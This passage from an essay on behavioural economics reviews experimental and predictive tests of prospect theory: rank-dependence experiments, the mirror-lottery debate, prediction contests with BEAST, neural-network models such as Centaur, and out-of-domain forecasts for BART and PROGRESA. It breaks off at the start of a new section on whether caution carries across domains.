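Bernheim and Sprenger tested the rank rule directly. They started with a gamble with prizes X, Y and Z, where Z is the smallest, added a few dollars to Y, and found how much they had to take away from Z to leave the person indifferent to the change. This "equalizing reduction" measures how heavily the person weights Y relative to Z. They then lowered X from above Y to below it, which moved Y from second-best prize to best but left the probabilities, Y, Z and Z's rank the same.

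Expected utility and the original prospect theory predict no change in the reduction, while the cumulative version predicts a large one. For example, if X has a 40% chance and Y a 30% chance, the 1992 curve gives Y a weight of 0.32 when it is the best prize and 0.16 when it is the second best. Using a curve estimated in the conventional way, Bernheim and Sprenger predicted that the reduction would be 22% to 46% smaller when X was the best prize. The actual changes were between −3% and +3%, and their estimates rule out, with 95% confidence, a change in the weights of more than 7%.

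A nearly straight weighting curve would also have produced no change, so the experimenters varied the probabilities while keeping the ranks fixed. The responses implied a clearly bent curve. *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice* (Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger, 2022) describes these results as a contradiction for cumulative prospect theory, which needs a straight curve to explain one set of answers and a strongly bent curve to explain the other.

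The original version also failed in another experiment, in which Bernheim and Sprenger split one prize into two slightly different prizes, each with half the probability. The original version predicts that people will pay noticeably more for the split gamble, as in the $99 example, and the cumulative version predicts almost no change. People paid noticeably less. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike gambles with more outcomes because they are harder to understand. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it has so far only accommodated the finding.

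The economist Peter Wakker argues in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* that the experiments captured well-known heuristics rather than genuine preferences, and that researchers had already published many violations of rank dependence. In a 2020 paper listed in *Working Papers by Peter P. Wakker*, he and three colleagues add that earlier experiments had run the same tests with procedures that avoid heuristics, and had confirmed rank dependence. Bernheim and Sprenger checked one obvious heuristic, in which people ignore a prize that both options share. They redesigned the task so that there was no shared prize to ignore, and still found no effect of rank.

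Wakker's distinction is hard to use in a predictive test. Cumulative prospect theory is a theory of what people choose, so it should also apply to choices they make with heuristics. If it applies to only some choices, its defenders need to say which ones before the experiment.

Other evidence on rank is mixed. When the worst prize was zero, Gonzalez and Wu's participants gave the middle prize more weight than the cumulative version allows, which fits Bernheim and Sprenger's result. But the cumulative version was accurate on average when every prize was positive, which is hard to square with that result. The stock-market result, one of the theory's best predictions, also depends on weighting by rank, the rule that did worst in the laboratory. The original version would give the same weight to each of the 60 equally likely monthly returns in a five-year period, so it does not predict that investors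 will overpay for lottery-like stocks.

### Gambles with the risk removed

The tests so far show whether a formula predicts choices. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the patterns in those choices have anything to do with risk. He described each gamble as 100 boxes of money. In a lottery, the participant received the contents of one box picked at random. In a "mirror" of that lottery, the participant received the average of all 100 boxes. With $25 in ten boxes and nothing in the rest, the lottery is a 10% chance of $25, while the mirror is a certain $2.50 described in a complicated way, so paying more or less than $2.50 for it is a mistake.

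The 184 people in the main experiment valued both lotteries and mirrors. They overpriced the mirrors of unlikely gains and underpriced the mirrors of likely ones, much as they did with the lotteries. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one task tended to show them strongly in the other (correlation 0.62), and only 14% showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes people make when a value is hard to work out, and that they are weak evidence about anyone's taste for risk.

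Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed his results to a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median price of a mirror was its true value, while the median prices of lotteries followed prospect theory. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as paying more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among participants who made no comprehension errors, 12.4% gave such answers.

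Careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a price at random between $0 and $25 will usually overprice a 10% chance of $25 and underprice a 90% chance of it.

*Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* (Oprea, 2025) replies that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, who improved as they went along. It also shows that the patterns in mirrors remain after excluding everyone who made an error, if one uses the mean instead of the median. About 75% of the wrong answers still err in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between the two tasks remains strong.

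Neither the median nor the mean is conclusive. The median does not show the large minority who made systematic errors, as Oprea says, but random answers distort the mean most. The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If people chose prices at random between $0 and $25, about 82% of their answers to the eight fourfold questions would err in prospect theory's direction. Careless answers could also produce the correlation, because a person who answers carelessly in one task probably does so in the other.

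A plain choice between a gamble and a sure amount avoids this problem, because random answers pull the results towards 50–50. Two follow-up experiments of this kind had conflicting results. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices over mirrors and lotteries were nearly identical, while Simonsohn cites one by George Wu in which they were very different.

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that people can misprice mirrors but draws the opposite conclusion, that the mispricing supports prospect theory. Wakker points out that Kahneman and Tversky based their curves on general principles of perception, such as how people judge brightness or temperature, and never claimed that the resulting choices were rational. They wrote in 1979 that such departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences".

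He is right about the history, but the equations don't predict the result. A mirror pays a fixed amount with certainty, so the formula values it at exactly that amount. Getting the distortion requires assuming that people treat the share of boxes as a probability, and that assumption is not part of the theory.

Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "preference". Oprea uses it to mean what would make a person better off by her own standards, and Wakker uses it to mean whatever her choices reveal. They agree that overweighting a 5% chance is often an error. So a weighting curve may predict what a person will pay for insurance, but neither would treat it as a measure of how much she wants to be insured.

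### Prices and choices

Preference reversals are another reason to doubt that a price reveals a stable value. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose a safe bet over a risky one and then put a higher price on the risky one. Many psychologists took such reversals as evidence that people lack stable preferences and instead construct their preferences as they answer.

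*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose a man truly values a gamble at $20, but his answers vary. His stated prices have a standard deviation of $2, and when he chooses directly, he acts as if his value varied with a standard deviation of $4. He will state a price below $18, which implies that he prefers $18 in cash to the gamble, 16% of the time. But if he chooses directly between the two, he will take the cash 31% of the time. He looks more cautious when he chooses than when he sets a price, although his preference is the same.

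If noise and preferences are both spread symmetrically and are unrelated to each other, stability requires only that the two percentages fall on the same side of 50%. O'Donoghue and colleagues checked this in 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 from two recent studies. Most experiments in both collections showed the familiar gap, with more caution in choices than in prices. But only 20% of the older experiments and 12% of the newer ones broke the weaker rule by more than sampling error could explain.

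That test is easy to pass, however. The newer studies recorded choices and prices from the same people, which allowed a more demanding test that assumes preferences and noise follow bell curves. Using this test, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable average preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. The gap between choices and prices had no consistent direction overall, but it depended on the type of problem. When people compared a sure amount with a gamble, they tended to be more cautious in choices if the gamble had two outcomes and more cautious in prices if it had three. With two risky gambles, there was no consistent difference. Some of the rejections may be due to the bell-curve assumption, since the prices were visibly skewed.

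This matters for prospect theory because researchers usually estimate its parameters by comparing two-outcome gambles with sure amounts. If the pattern holds, parameters estimated from prices will tend to overstate how often people accept such gambles when they have to choose.

### Failing exact tests and still being useful

Defenders of prospect theory can concede most of this. Gonzalez and Wu write that neither version is perfect, but both explain three-outcome prices significantly better than expected utility does. They recommend the cumulative version for applied work because it can accommodate unusual individuals, extends easily to any number of outcomes, and can describe average behaviour with only one more parameter than expected utility. If an economist needs to predict the price of an unfamiliar gamble to within about 7%, the fact that people sometimes choose an inferior gamble when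 its inferiority is carefully disguised is little reason to abandon the cumulative version.

Studies of individuals give this view some support. In *To each their own theory*, Peterson, Mancoridis and Griffiths fitted 23 models to each of 300 people, who had each made 300 choices, and scored the models on held-out choices. Prospect theory was among the models that most often predicted best, but even the most successful model was best for fewer than 60 people, and most of the others were best for at least one person. Prospect theory has also lost open prediction contests to models that combine several mechanisms.

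The defence is strongest when the theory is compared with expected utility at predicting average prices, and weaker when the theory's parts are taken to describe how people value gambles. Birnbaum's gambles and the equalizing reductions were designed to test the rule for combining prizes and probabilities, and an approximately correct price doesn't show that people use that rule. In Gonzalez and Wu's example, two incompatible rules gave prices only $16 apart, and the median answer fell between them.

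## Prediction contests, large datasets and theory-free predictors

Anyone can enter an open prediction contest, so it can test models quite different from prospect theory, which a comparison between two versions of that theory leaves out. In contests in 2015 and 2018, the leading forecasts came from a model called BEAST and models derived from it. BEAST has no value curve or probability curve, both of which prospect theory uses. Researchers have since collected enough data on people's choices to train predictors that start with no theory of choice. Some of these predict better than the best-known theories when the new choices resemble the training data.

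### How the contests worked

*From Anomalies to Forecasts* (Erev, Ert and colleagues) introduced BEAST and reported the 2015 contest. The organisers drew all the problems from a single space that contains 14 well-known patterns in choice, including the Allais choices, loss aversion and reluctance to bet on unknown odds. Entrants therefore needed one model for all these patterns and the ordinary gambles in between. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2018 contest, which kept the format but allowed both options, instead of only one, to have up to ten outcomes.

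A participant saw descriptions of two options and chose between them 25 times. She saw no results for the first five choices. After each later choice, she saw what both options had paid. In some problems, the description of one option left out its probabilities.

For the 2018 contest, the organisers published people's choices on 210 problems, 150 from the first contest and 60 from a new experiment, along with the code for two baseline models. They then randomly generated 60 more problems and gave them to 240 people, with about 120 people answering each problem. Entrants had to submit a finished program by 24 July without seeing these problems. The organisers released the problems the next day, and released the choices after the entrants had run their programs. For each problem, a program had to predict the share of people choosing the second option in each of five blocks of five choices,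 for a total of 300 predictions. The program with the lowest mean squared error won.

In a survey after the contest, people who had worked on an entry said they had tried 12.6 models on average. Trying that many models would make the winner of an ordinary model comparison hard to trust, but in this contest the test answers were still secret while people were trying them.

### How BEAST chooses

The name stands for "best estimate and sampling tools". Prospect theory values each gamble separately and compares the totals. In BEAST, a simulated person compares the average payoffs of the two gambles and then adjusts that comparison by imagining a few ways things might turn out. Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, give the rule for gambles with stated odds. The person picks A over B if

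(EV_A − EV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0,

where EV is a gamble's average payoff, ST is the average of the payoffs she imagines for it, and e is a random error. The choice takes five steps:

1. Take the difference between the two average payoffs.
2. Pick one of four sampling tools at random and use it to imagine one outcome from each gamble. Repeat this a small number of times.
3. Average the imagined outcomes for each gamble and take the difference.
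4. Add the two differences and the random error. If one gamble is at least as good as the other in every respect, leave the error out.
5. Choose A if the total is positive and B if it is negative.

The tools differ in what they do with the description:

- **Unbiased** draws an outcome using the stated odds.
- **Uniform** ignores the odds and treats every listed outcome as equally likely.
- **Contingent pessimism** takes the worst outcome, if a comparison of the two gambles' worst outcomes meets a set condition.
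- **Sign** uses the stated odds but records only whether the outcome is a gain, a loss or nothing.

Suppose a woman can have $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. The gamble's average payoff is $3.20, so it starts 20 cents ahead. She then imagines three outcomes. The unbiased tool gives $4 from the gamble, while the uniform and pessimistic tools each give nothing. Compared with the certain $3, the gamble is ahead by $1 once and behind by $3 twice, an average of −$1.67. Adding the initial 20 cents brings the total to −$1.47, so she takes the $3 unless the random error is large. If she had used the unbiased tool all three times, she would have had a 51% chance of imagining three wins, and the total would have favoured the gamble by $1.20.

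The model can produce behavior that looks like either overweighting or underweighting of rare events. The uniform tool treats a 1% chance of a large prize as an even chance, so people who use it look as though they overweight small probabilities. But someone who draws five outcomes with the unbiased tool will miss a 5% outcome 77% of the time, and will then choose as if it couldn't happen. A lucky draw for one gamble also tends to go with a lucky draw for the other. This correlation makes the choice sensitive to regret, because a gamble that usually pays a little more than the other will win most of the imagined comparisons.

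### The 2018 scores

Plonsky and colleagues converted the error of each of the 20 entries into an equivalent number of observations, so a higher score is better.

| Entry | Rank | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning combined with BEAST | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best purely behavioural model, based heavily on BEAST | 2 | 22.7 |
| The only entry with no behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

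The winner used gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by those before it. Its inputs were the description of the problem, features derived from BEAST's ingredients, and BEAST's own forecast. The winner's forecasts stayed close to BEAST's, with a correlation of 0.963.

The gap between the top two entries is well within sampling error, as are most of the other gaps, and fourteen entries were not significantly worse than the winner. All seven entries that combined machine learning with theory used forecasts from BEAST or a close variant, but the organisers had supplied BEAST as a baseline, so we can infer little from its popularity about whether another theory would have worked as well. The clearest result is that the entry without theory scored significantly worse than the winner, though it was only one team's attempt and was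 trained on only 210 problems.

Plonsky and colleagues then compared BEAST with older theories on gambles with stated odds and before any feedback, where the older theories ought to be strongest. They fitted the older theories to 182 problems of this kind, then tested them and BEAST on 48 others.

| Model | By itself | As an input to a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| Cumulative prospect theory with random error | 7.2 | 7.6 |
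| Decision by sampling | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Cumulative prospect theory without error | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.6 | 3.7 |

(Decision by sampling makes choices through a series of simple comparisons with remembered amounts and odds. The priority heuristic compares worst outcomes first and looks further only if they are close.)

Both versions of prospect theory use the same equations for value and probability, but adding an equation for random error raised the score from about 1 to 7.2. A test that looks like a test of values therefore depended heavily on the assumption about error. BEAST simulates a population whose members differ in how many outcomes they imagine and how noisy they are, while the comparison gave prospect theory a single set of parameters for everyone. Letting those parameters vary between people might have closed some of the gap with BEAST. BEAST may also have done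 better because its developers built it for this space of problems.

In the contest's other track, entrants predicted the choices of individuals. They received the choices of 30 people on 25 problems, 625 choices per person, and had to predict what the same people chose on five further problems, for which they were given other people's choices. None of the 12 entries beat a baseline that assumed each person would behave like the average of everyone else, and the winning entry was little more than such an average. No entrant found a usable way to predict how a person would differ from the average.

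*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) is the published account of the contest. It names the winning model BEAST-GB and tests it further. On two large datasets, BEAST-GB predicted choices more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also predicted choices in experimental settings it had not been trained on, and was more accurate there than using people's choices in other settings as the prediction. This was a harder test than the contest, which drew its training and test problems from the same space.

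### A ranking that favoured prospect theory

*The Wisdom of Model Crowds* (He, Analytis and Bhatia, 2021) compared 58 published models on 19 existing datasets from more than 800 people, fitting each model to some of a person's choices and testing it on the rest. A version of cumulative prospect theory predicted best, both for gambles with only gains and for gambles that mixed gains and losses. Nearly all the best models transformed both payoffs and probabilities nonlinearly, and the paper concluded that these two transformations were key to accurate prediction.

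BEAST was not among the 58. The comparison left out models that need simulation to produce a forecast, because these are hard to fit. Agassi and Plonsky repeated the analysis with BEAST included, after dropping four datasets with errors. Three had labels that did not match the gambles, and in the fourth many problems appeared twice, so test answers leaked into the training data. They also tested a more flexible version, AdaBEAST, which removes the separate term for average payoffs and lets the frequency of each sampling tool vary. The original BEAST did reasonably well on mixed gambles and badly on gains. AdaBEAST came fifth on mixed gambles and tenth on gains.

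Agassi and Plonsky attribute the remaining difference mainly to how the gambles were chosen. In most of the datasets, experimenters designed the problems by hand, sometimes to show how a carefully built set of gambles can shift people's choices. Only two datasets consisted entirely of randomly generated problems, and AdaBEAST beat all 58 rivals on both. But one of the two came from the work that introduced BEAST, and Agassi and Plonsky designed AdaBEAST after the original ranking had appeared. Their explanation is plausible but needs a test on random problems that neither side has used.

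The results also depended on whose choices the models had to predict. In tests by He and colleagues, each model predicted the choices of people whose other choices were already in its data, whereas contest entrants had to forecast the average choices of a new group. When Agassi and Plonsky withheld all of a person's choices from the models, BEAST and AdaBEAST both moved into the top three on mixed gambles, statistically indistinguishable from prospect theory.

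The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Prospect theory predicts well when an analyst can fit it to a particular person and the gambles are of the traditional kind, while BEAST is good at forecasting how a new group will respond to randomly drawn problems. Neither collection of gambles is a sample of the risks people face outside the laboratory, so a ranking based on either one can't establish which theory is more accurate in general.

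### Can a model predict people too well?

Sifar and Srivastava (2022), in *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models*, doubt that the small differences at the top of these rankings are meaningful. They gave 58 people choices between safe and risky options and repeated half the problems a week or two later. The shares of people taking the risky option on each problem had a correlation of 0.85 between the two sessions. The winner of a 2010 contest had reached correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 on that contest's data. Sifar and Srivastava concluded that such models match people's choices more closely than people's own repeated choices do, and that accuracy beyond the retest correlation is largely an illusion.

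They also point out that a model can't perfectly match two sessions whose results differ. If the sessions correlate at 0.85 and a model correlates at 0.98 with one of them, its correlation with the other can be at most 0.94.

The retest correlation, however, underestimates the highest score a model can reach. Suppose the shares in each session equal some stable set of shares plus chance error. Error in both sessions lowers the correlation between them, but a model that predicted the stable shares exactly would have no error of its own. If the sessions correlate at 0.85, that model would correlate at √0.85, or about 0.92, with either one. A true theory should therefore score about 0.92 on equally noisy data, even though this exceeds the retest correlation.

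Small samples could also explain much of the disagreement between the sessions. Each person repeated only half of the 60 problems, so each retest compares about 29 answers with 29 others. If the true rate of risk-taking on a problem is 30%, chance alone would produce a mean squared difference of about 0.014 between two independent sets of 29 answers, and the observed difference was 0.0116. The 2018 contest had about 120 people per problem, each making five choices in every block, so its averages were much steadier and a model could legitimately match them more closely.

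The experiment is better evidence about individuals. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect consistency, the typical person's two sets of answers scored only 0.32. Sifar and Srivastava also ran 16 well-known models on their data in order of publication. Maximising average payoff came close to the retest benchmark for group averages, and later theories barely improved on it there, although they predicted individuals better. This is a reason not to declare a winner by a few per cent, but it doesn't show that the much larger gaps in the 2018 contest were illusory.

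### Searching for theories with neural networks

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) presented choices13k, a dataset of more than 13,000 problems. The previous largest dataset had fewer than 300. The paper's main analysis used 9,831 of the problems in choices13k.

They used neural networks to search for the best theory of each type, instead of testing existing formulas. For expected utility, they fixed the theory's rule for combining utilities and probabilities and let a network learn any utility curve. For prospect theory, they let a second network learn the probability curve. A third class allowed any method of valuing a gamble, as long as the value didn't depend on the alternative. The last class had no restrictions, so the alternative could affect the prediction in any way. They trained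 each network on about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the option most people chose.

| Type of theory | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned utility curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, learned utility and probability curves | 82.3% |
| No restrictions | 84.8% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |

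The learned utility curve looked much like the ones theorists had drawn, with each extra dollar adding less and losses treated differently from gains. The learned probability curve overweighted small and medium probabilities, but much less than in most applications of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly because classic experiments used a narrower range of problems. They also found that the cumulative version of prospect theory did better than the original when trained on as few problems as earlier studies had used, but slightly worse when trained on all their data. Gonzalez and Wu's three-outcome prices also favoured the original version.

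Weighting the probabilities nonlinearly improved prediction less than either of the later steps did. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. Except for BEAST, existing theories that include some such dependence did no better than prospect theory. The unrestricted network overtook BEAST once it had enough data.

The unrestricted network doesn't show what the dependence is, so Peterson and colleagues built a simpler model to imitate the network. Their model, a mixture of theories, has two utility curves, one with loss aversion and one without, and two probability curves, one straight and one that overweights small probabilities. The weight on each curve depends on both gambles. Where every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model predicts a fixed share of mistakes instead of using the curves. It predicted about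 as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data. On this account, how far prospect theory's curves apply depends on the problem, especially on how large and varied the possible outcomes are, so the curves are not a permanent feature of a person's tastes.

The improvement is modest in absolute terms. On 1,000 new problems, the unrestricted network would predict about 34 more majority choices correctly than expected utility. With only as much data as earlier experiments had collected, theories devised by people generally predicted better than the networks. Similarly, expected utility predicted better than richer theories in Stahl's experiment when there were few choices to learn from.

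### The dataset's own bias

The choices13k participants were all online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, whereas the contests had tested students in laboratories. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) checked whether a model trained on one group could predict the other's choices. The table gives mean squared errors on held-out problems, multiplied by 100. "Pretrained" networks first learned to imitate BEAST on a large set of invented problems.

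| Model | 2015 contest | 2018 contest | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Network, pretrained, then laboratory choices | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| The same network with added noise | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
| Network, online choices only | 1.94 | 2.38 | 1.30 |
| Network, pretrained, then online choices | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |

Each network predicts choices well for the kind of participant it was trained on and much worse for the other kind. The online data contain dozens of times as many problems as the laboratory data, yet a network trained on them predicts laboratory choices worse than BEAST does. Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause, since the same network accurately predicts online workers' choices on new problems.

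To find the cause, Thomas and colleagues examined where the two networks disagreed. The prizes and probabilities alone explained only 12% of the variation in the disagreement. Adding features such as the difference in average payoff and the chance that one gamble would beat the other raised this to 58%. Compared with the laboratory network's forecasts, the online network's were shifted most toward 50–50 when one option was plainly better. When one gamble was at least as good as the other in every respect, typically 84–100% of laboratory participants chose it, compared with 62–97% of online workers.

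This pattern suggests carelessness among the online workers. Thomas and colleagues took the laboratory network and assumed that some workers guess at random, while the rest choose as the students did but less decisively. The best-fitting version had 27.6% of workers guessing and multiplied everyone else's log-odds by 0.62. If 95% of students choose the better option, the model predicts that about 86% of the attentive workers will, and 76% of all workers, including the guessers. These two adjustments reduced the error on online choices from 2.77 to 1.53, but the rest of the gap remains unexplained. Thomas and colleagues estimated both numbers from the online choices, so the result was not a forecast, though two numbers are very few for more than 13,000 problems.

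The finding also affects how to interpret the mixture of theories. Peterson and colleagues designed it after noticing that the unrestricted network improved most on two kinds of problem, one of which was gambles where one option was obviously better. Online workers also differ most from students on these gambles. The fixed share of mistakes in the mixture model may therefore partly reflect how many workers weren't paying attention, and a model trained on those data would predict the same share of mistakes for people who were.

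### Centaur

Centaur, released in October 2024 and published in a journal in 2025, extends the same approach well beyond gambles. Its developers took an existing language model and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments in which over 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. Psych-101 includes choices13k and the 2018 contest data. Given a transcript up to some point, Centaur predicts the person's next response.

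The developers tested it at several levels of difficulty:

- **New people in familiar experiments.** Centaur predicted them better than existing cognitive models did.
- **A new cover story.** The task stayed the same, but the story around it changed.
- **A changed structure.** One test added a third option to a type of task that had only two in the training data.
- **A new domain.** Here the test was on logical reasoning, which the training experiments did not cover.

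Centaur's predictions remained good at every level, which is an unusually wide range for one model. No one has attempted anything similar with a theory of value. The results for the changed structure and the new domain are more persuasive, since a lookup table could also do well when only the people are new.

One objection to Centaur is that it relies on shortcuts. Its input includes the person's earlier answers, and people often repeat themselves. If someone repeats her last choice nine times in ten, a model that copies that choice will be right 90% of the time without any information about the prizes. Critics removed the task descriptions and found that Centaur could still predict well on some tasks. Its accuracy on those tasks is therefore not evidence that it has captured how people weigh the options.

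A related test changed the instructions, for example by telling the participant always to pick a particular option. Centaur tended to keep giving the answers people had given under the original instructions. This is more damaging, because much of the appeal of such a model is that a researcher could describe a new experiment to it and learn what people would do. The result doesn't undermine Centaur's record on experiments that resemble its training data, but a researcher can't assume that it will respond to a change in wording as people would.

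Others let Centaur generate whole sequences of behaviour instead of predicting one real answer at a time. In ordinary prediction, the person's real choice replaces the model's prediction in the transcript after each step. In a simulation, the transcript contains only the model's own earlier choices, and the resulting behaviour can differ markedly from people's. A model can therefore predict the next choice very well and still be a poor substitute for a participant.

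The last objection is that Centaur isn't a theory, since it has billions of parameters and none of them stands for a value, a belief or an error. Centaur can still be accurate, but its success can't confirm any account of what people value. It can give theories a level of accuracy to aim for. If Centaur predicts an experiment much better than the best theory does, the choices contain some regularity that the theory doesn't capture.

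### What a theory adds to a better predictor

Theories still improve prediction, even with large datasets. In Thomas and colleagues' results, pretraining a network on BEAST's forecasts reduced its error from 1.30 to 1.00 on online choices and from 2.38 to 1.56 on the 2018 laboratory choices. Pretraining helped even though the network then learned from thousands of real problems in both cases, and even though BEAST alone predicted online workers' choices poorly. BEAST-GB's results also suggest that theories improve prediction. A theory that is partly wrong can still provide information about types of problems that are scarce in the training data.

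Theorists can also use a predictor to decide what to investigate. *To each their own theory* found that no single theory suits most people, and the mixture model is one way to combine several. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) applied the same procedure to two-player games, using more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 games. A neural network predicted people's moves better than the leading theories did, and the researchers then modified it into a model they could interpret.

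Interpreting the networks still depends heavily on existing ideas. When Thomas and colleagues applied a popular automatic method for explaining networks, it did not lead them straightforwardly to the features that distinguished online workers from students. Those features came from decades of research on choice. People also came up with the idea that the workers were guessing. That idea used only two numbers and explained more of the disagreement between the networks than the whole list of features did.

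Anyone studying what people value needs that step. Suppose 76% of a group choose the better of two gambles. Everyone in the group might have a mild preference for it, or most might have a strong preference while more than a quarter guess. A predictor trained on the group would correctly forecast 76% in either case. But the two cases differ in how much the gamble matters to the people choosing it, and in what they would choose if they paid attention.

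## Whether measured preferences carry over to other kinds of choice

A model can also fail when the kind of choice changes. If a utility function describes what a person values, and not just how she answers one sort of question, then measuring it on one kind of choice should help forecast her choices of another kind. Two forecasts of how people would respond to public projects were very close. Researchers who followed the same people from gambles to insurance, savings or advice have mostly found weaker links between their choices.

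### A railway nobody had ridden

In the early 1970s, San Francisco was building an electric rail system, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), which was officially forecast to carry about 15% of trips to work. According to McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, that figure was based very loosely on a "gravity" model, with some local boosterism added. A gravity model assumes that travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with the journey time between them. It doesn't explain why one person drives and another takes the bus, so it is little help in forecasting the use of a kind of transport that doesn't exist yet.

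The economist McFadden modelled the choices of individual commuters. Each option's utility is the sum of V, which depends on features such as minutes and dollars, and a random part that varies from person to person. The logit model makes the usual assumption about the random part, and the share of people choosing an option is then e^V divided by the sum of e^V over all the options.

Suppose that people's choices between cars and buses imply that each minute lowers V by 0.05 and each dollar lowers it by 0.5. Planners then announce a train that takes 35 minutes and costs $2.

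| Option | Time and cost | V | Share before the train | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 30 minutes, $2 | −2.50 | 62% | 42% |
| Bus | 50 minutes, $1 | −3.00 | 38% | 25% |
| Train | 35 minutes, $2 | −2.75 | – | 33% |

The forecast needs no data on train passengers. The weights come from cars and buses, and the timetable and fares supply the rest.

McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, made their forecast, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running.

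| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Actual, 1975 | Forecast minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 points |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 points |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 points |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 points |

The accuracy of the BART figure was partly luck, since the model missed the other three shares by one to four points. But even a four-point miss on BART would have been less than half the official forecast's error.

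McFadden concedes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so underestimated the importance of having a bus or car to reach the station. They also predicted too many bus riders and too few drivers. The simple logit model may have contributed to this, because it assumes that a new train draws passengers from cars and buses in proportion to their existing shares. If the train appeals mainly to people who would otherwise take the bus, the model will produce errors in those directions.

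### Families kept out of the estimation

In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families when their children attended school regularly. The government randomly divided 506 villages into a group that received the programme and a control group. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) used this experiment to test a model of how parents decide whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. They fitted the model to data on the control families and on the other families before payments started, so no family in the data had yet been paid for sending a child to school.

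Todd and Wolpin could still forecast the effect of a subsidy because school already had a price, the wage that a child could have earned instead. Suppose a family has 1,000 pesos of other income, its child could earn 300, and the subsidy is 200. The family ends up with 1,200 pesos if the child goes to school and 1,300 if the child works. An unsubsidised family with 1,200 pesos of other income and a child who could earn 100 faces the same two options. If the two families have similar tastes, the second family's choice predicts the first's. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) sets out this reasoning for a welfare payment. Their schooling model is far more complicated, but it also assumes that a peso is worth the same to a family wherever it comes from.

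In the subsidised villages, the forecast attendance rates for children aged 12 to 15 were within one percentage point of the actual rates, roughly 75% for girls and 77% for boys. Attendance would have been fairly high without the subsidy, so predicting the change it caused is a harder test. One forecast for girls was a rise of 10.1 points, and the experiment gave a rise of between 7.9 and 10.3 points, depending on the method of calculation. The model predicted about as large a rise for boys, but the experimental effect was smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero.

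That error may be partly due to chance, because the analysis covered only landless families, and in the full sample the subsidy affected boys about as much as girls. Other errors are less likely to be due to chance. Among children who were behind in school but had finished sixth grade, the model overpredicted attendance by 7.2 percentage points for girls and 8.4 for boys. Its predicted attendance rates for 12-to-15-year-olds without the subsidy also tended to be a few points too low. Its predictions with the subsidy were nearly right, so the model probably overestimated the subsidy's effect by a few points.

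Random assignment makes this a better test than most. The families in the two groups had the same tastes on average, so a difference in tastes couldn't explain a failed forecast. But the method can't detect a preference that people had no chance to show in their earlier choices. In Todd and Wolpin's example, some women may feel a stigma in accepting welfare. Their decisions before the programme exists won't reveal this, so a model fitted to those decisions will overestimate how many of them sign up.

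An accurate forecast doesn't settle what the families value, either. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago fitted a different model to data from the same programme, including the subsidised families. In the first model parents weigh all their children's interests together, while in the second they consider each child separately. Both models imply that moving money from the early grades, where almost every child already attends, to the later ones would keep more older children in school, so a government could use either for that decision without knowing which describes the families better.

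The BART forecast used commuting choices to predict commuting, and the PROGRESA forecast used schooling choices to predict schooling, so each stayed within one area of life. Both also predicted group averages, in which individual peculiarities tend to cancel out. The research on risk comes closer to testing predictions in a new area of life, which was the hardest test in the earlier ranking of hold-outs.

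### Is a cautious person cautious about everything?

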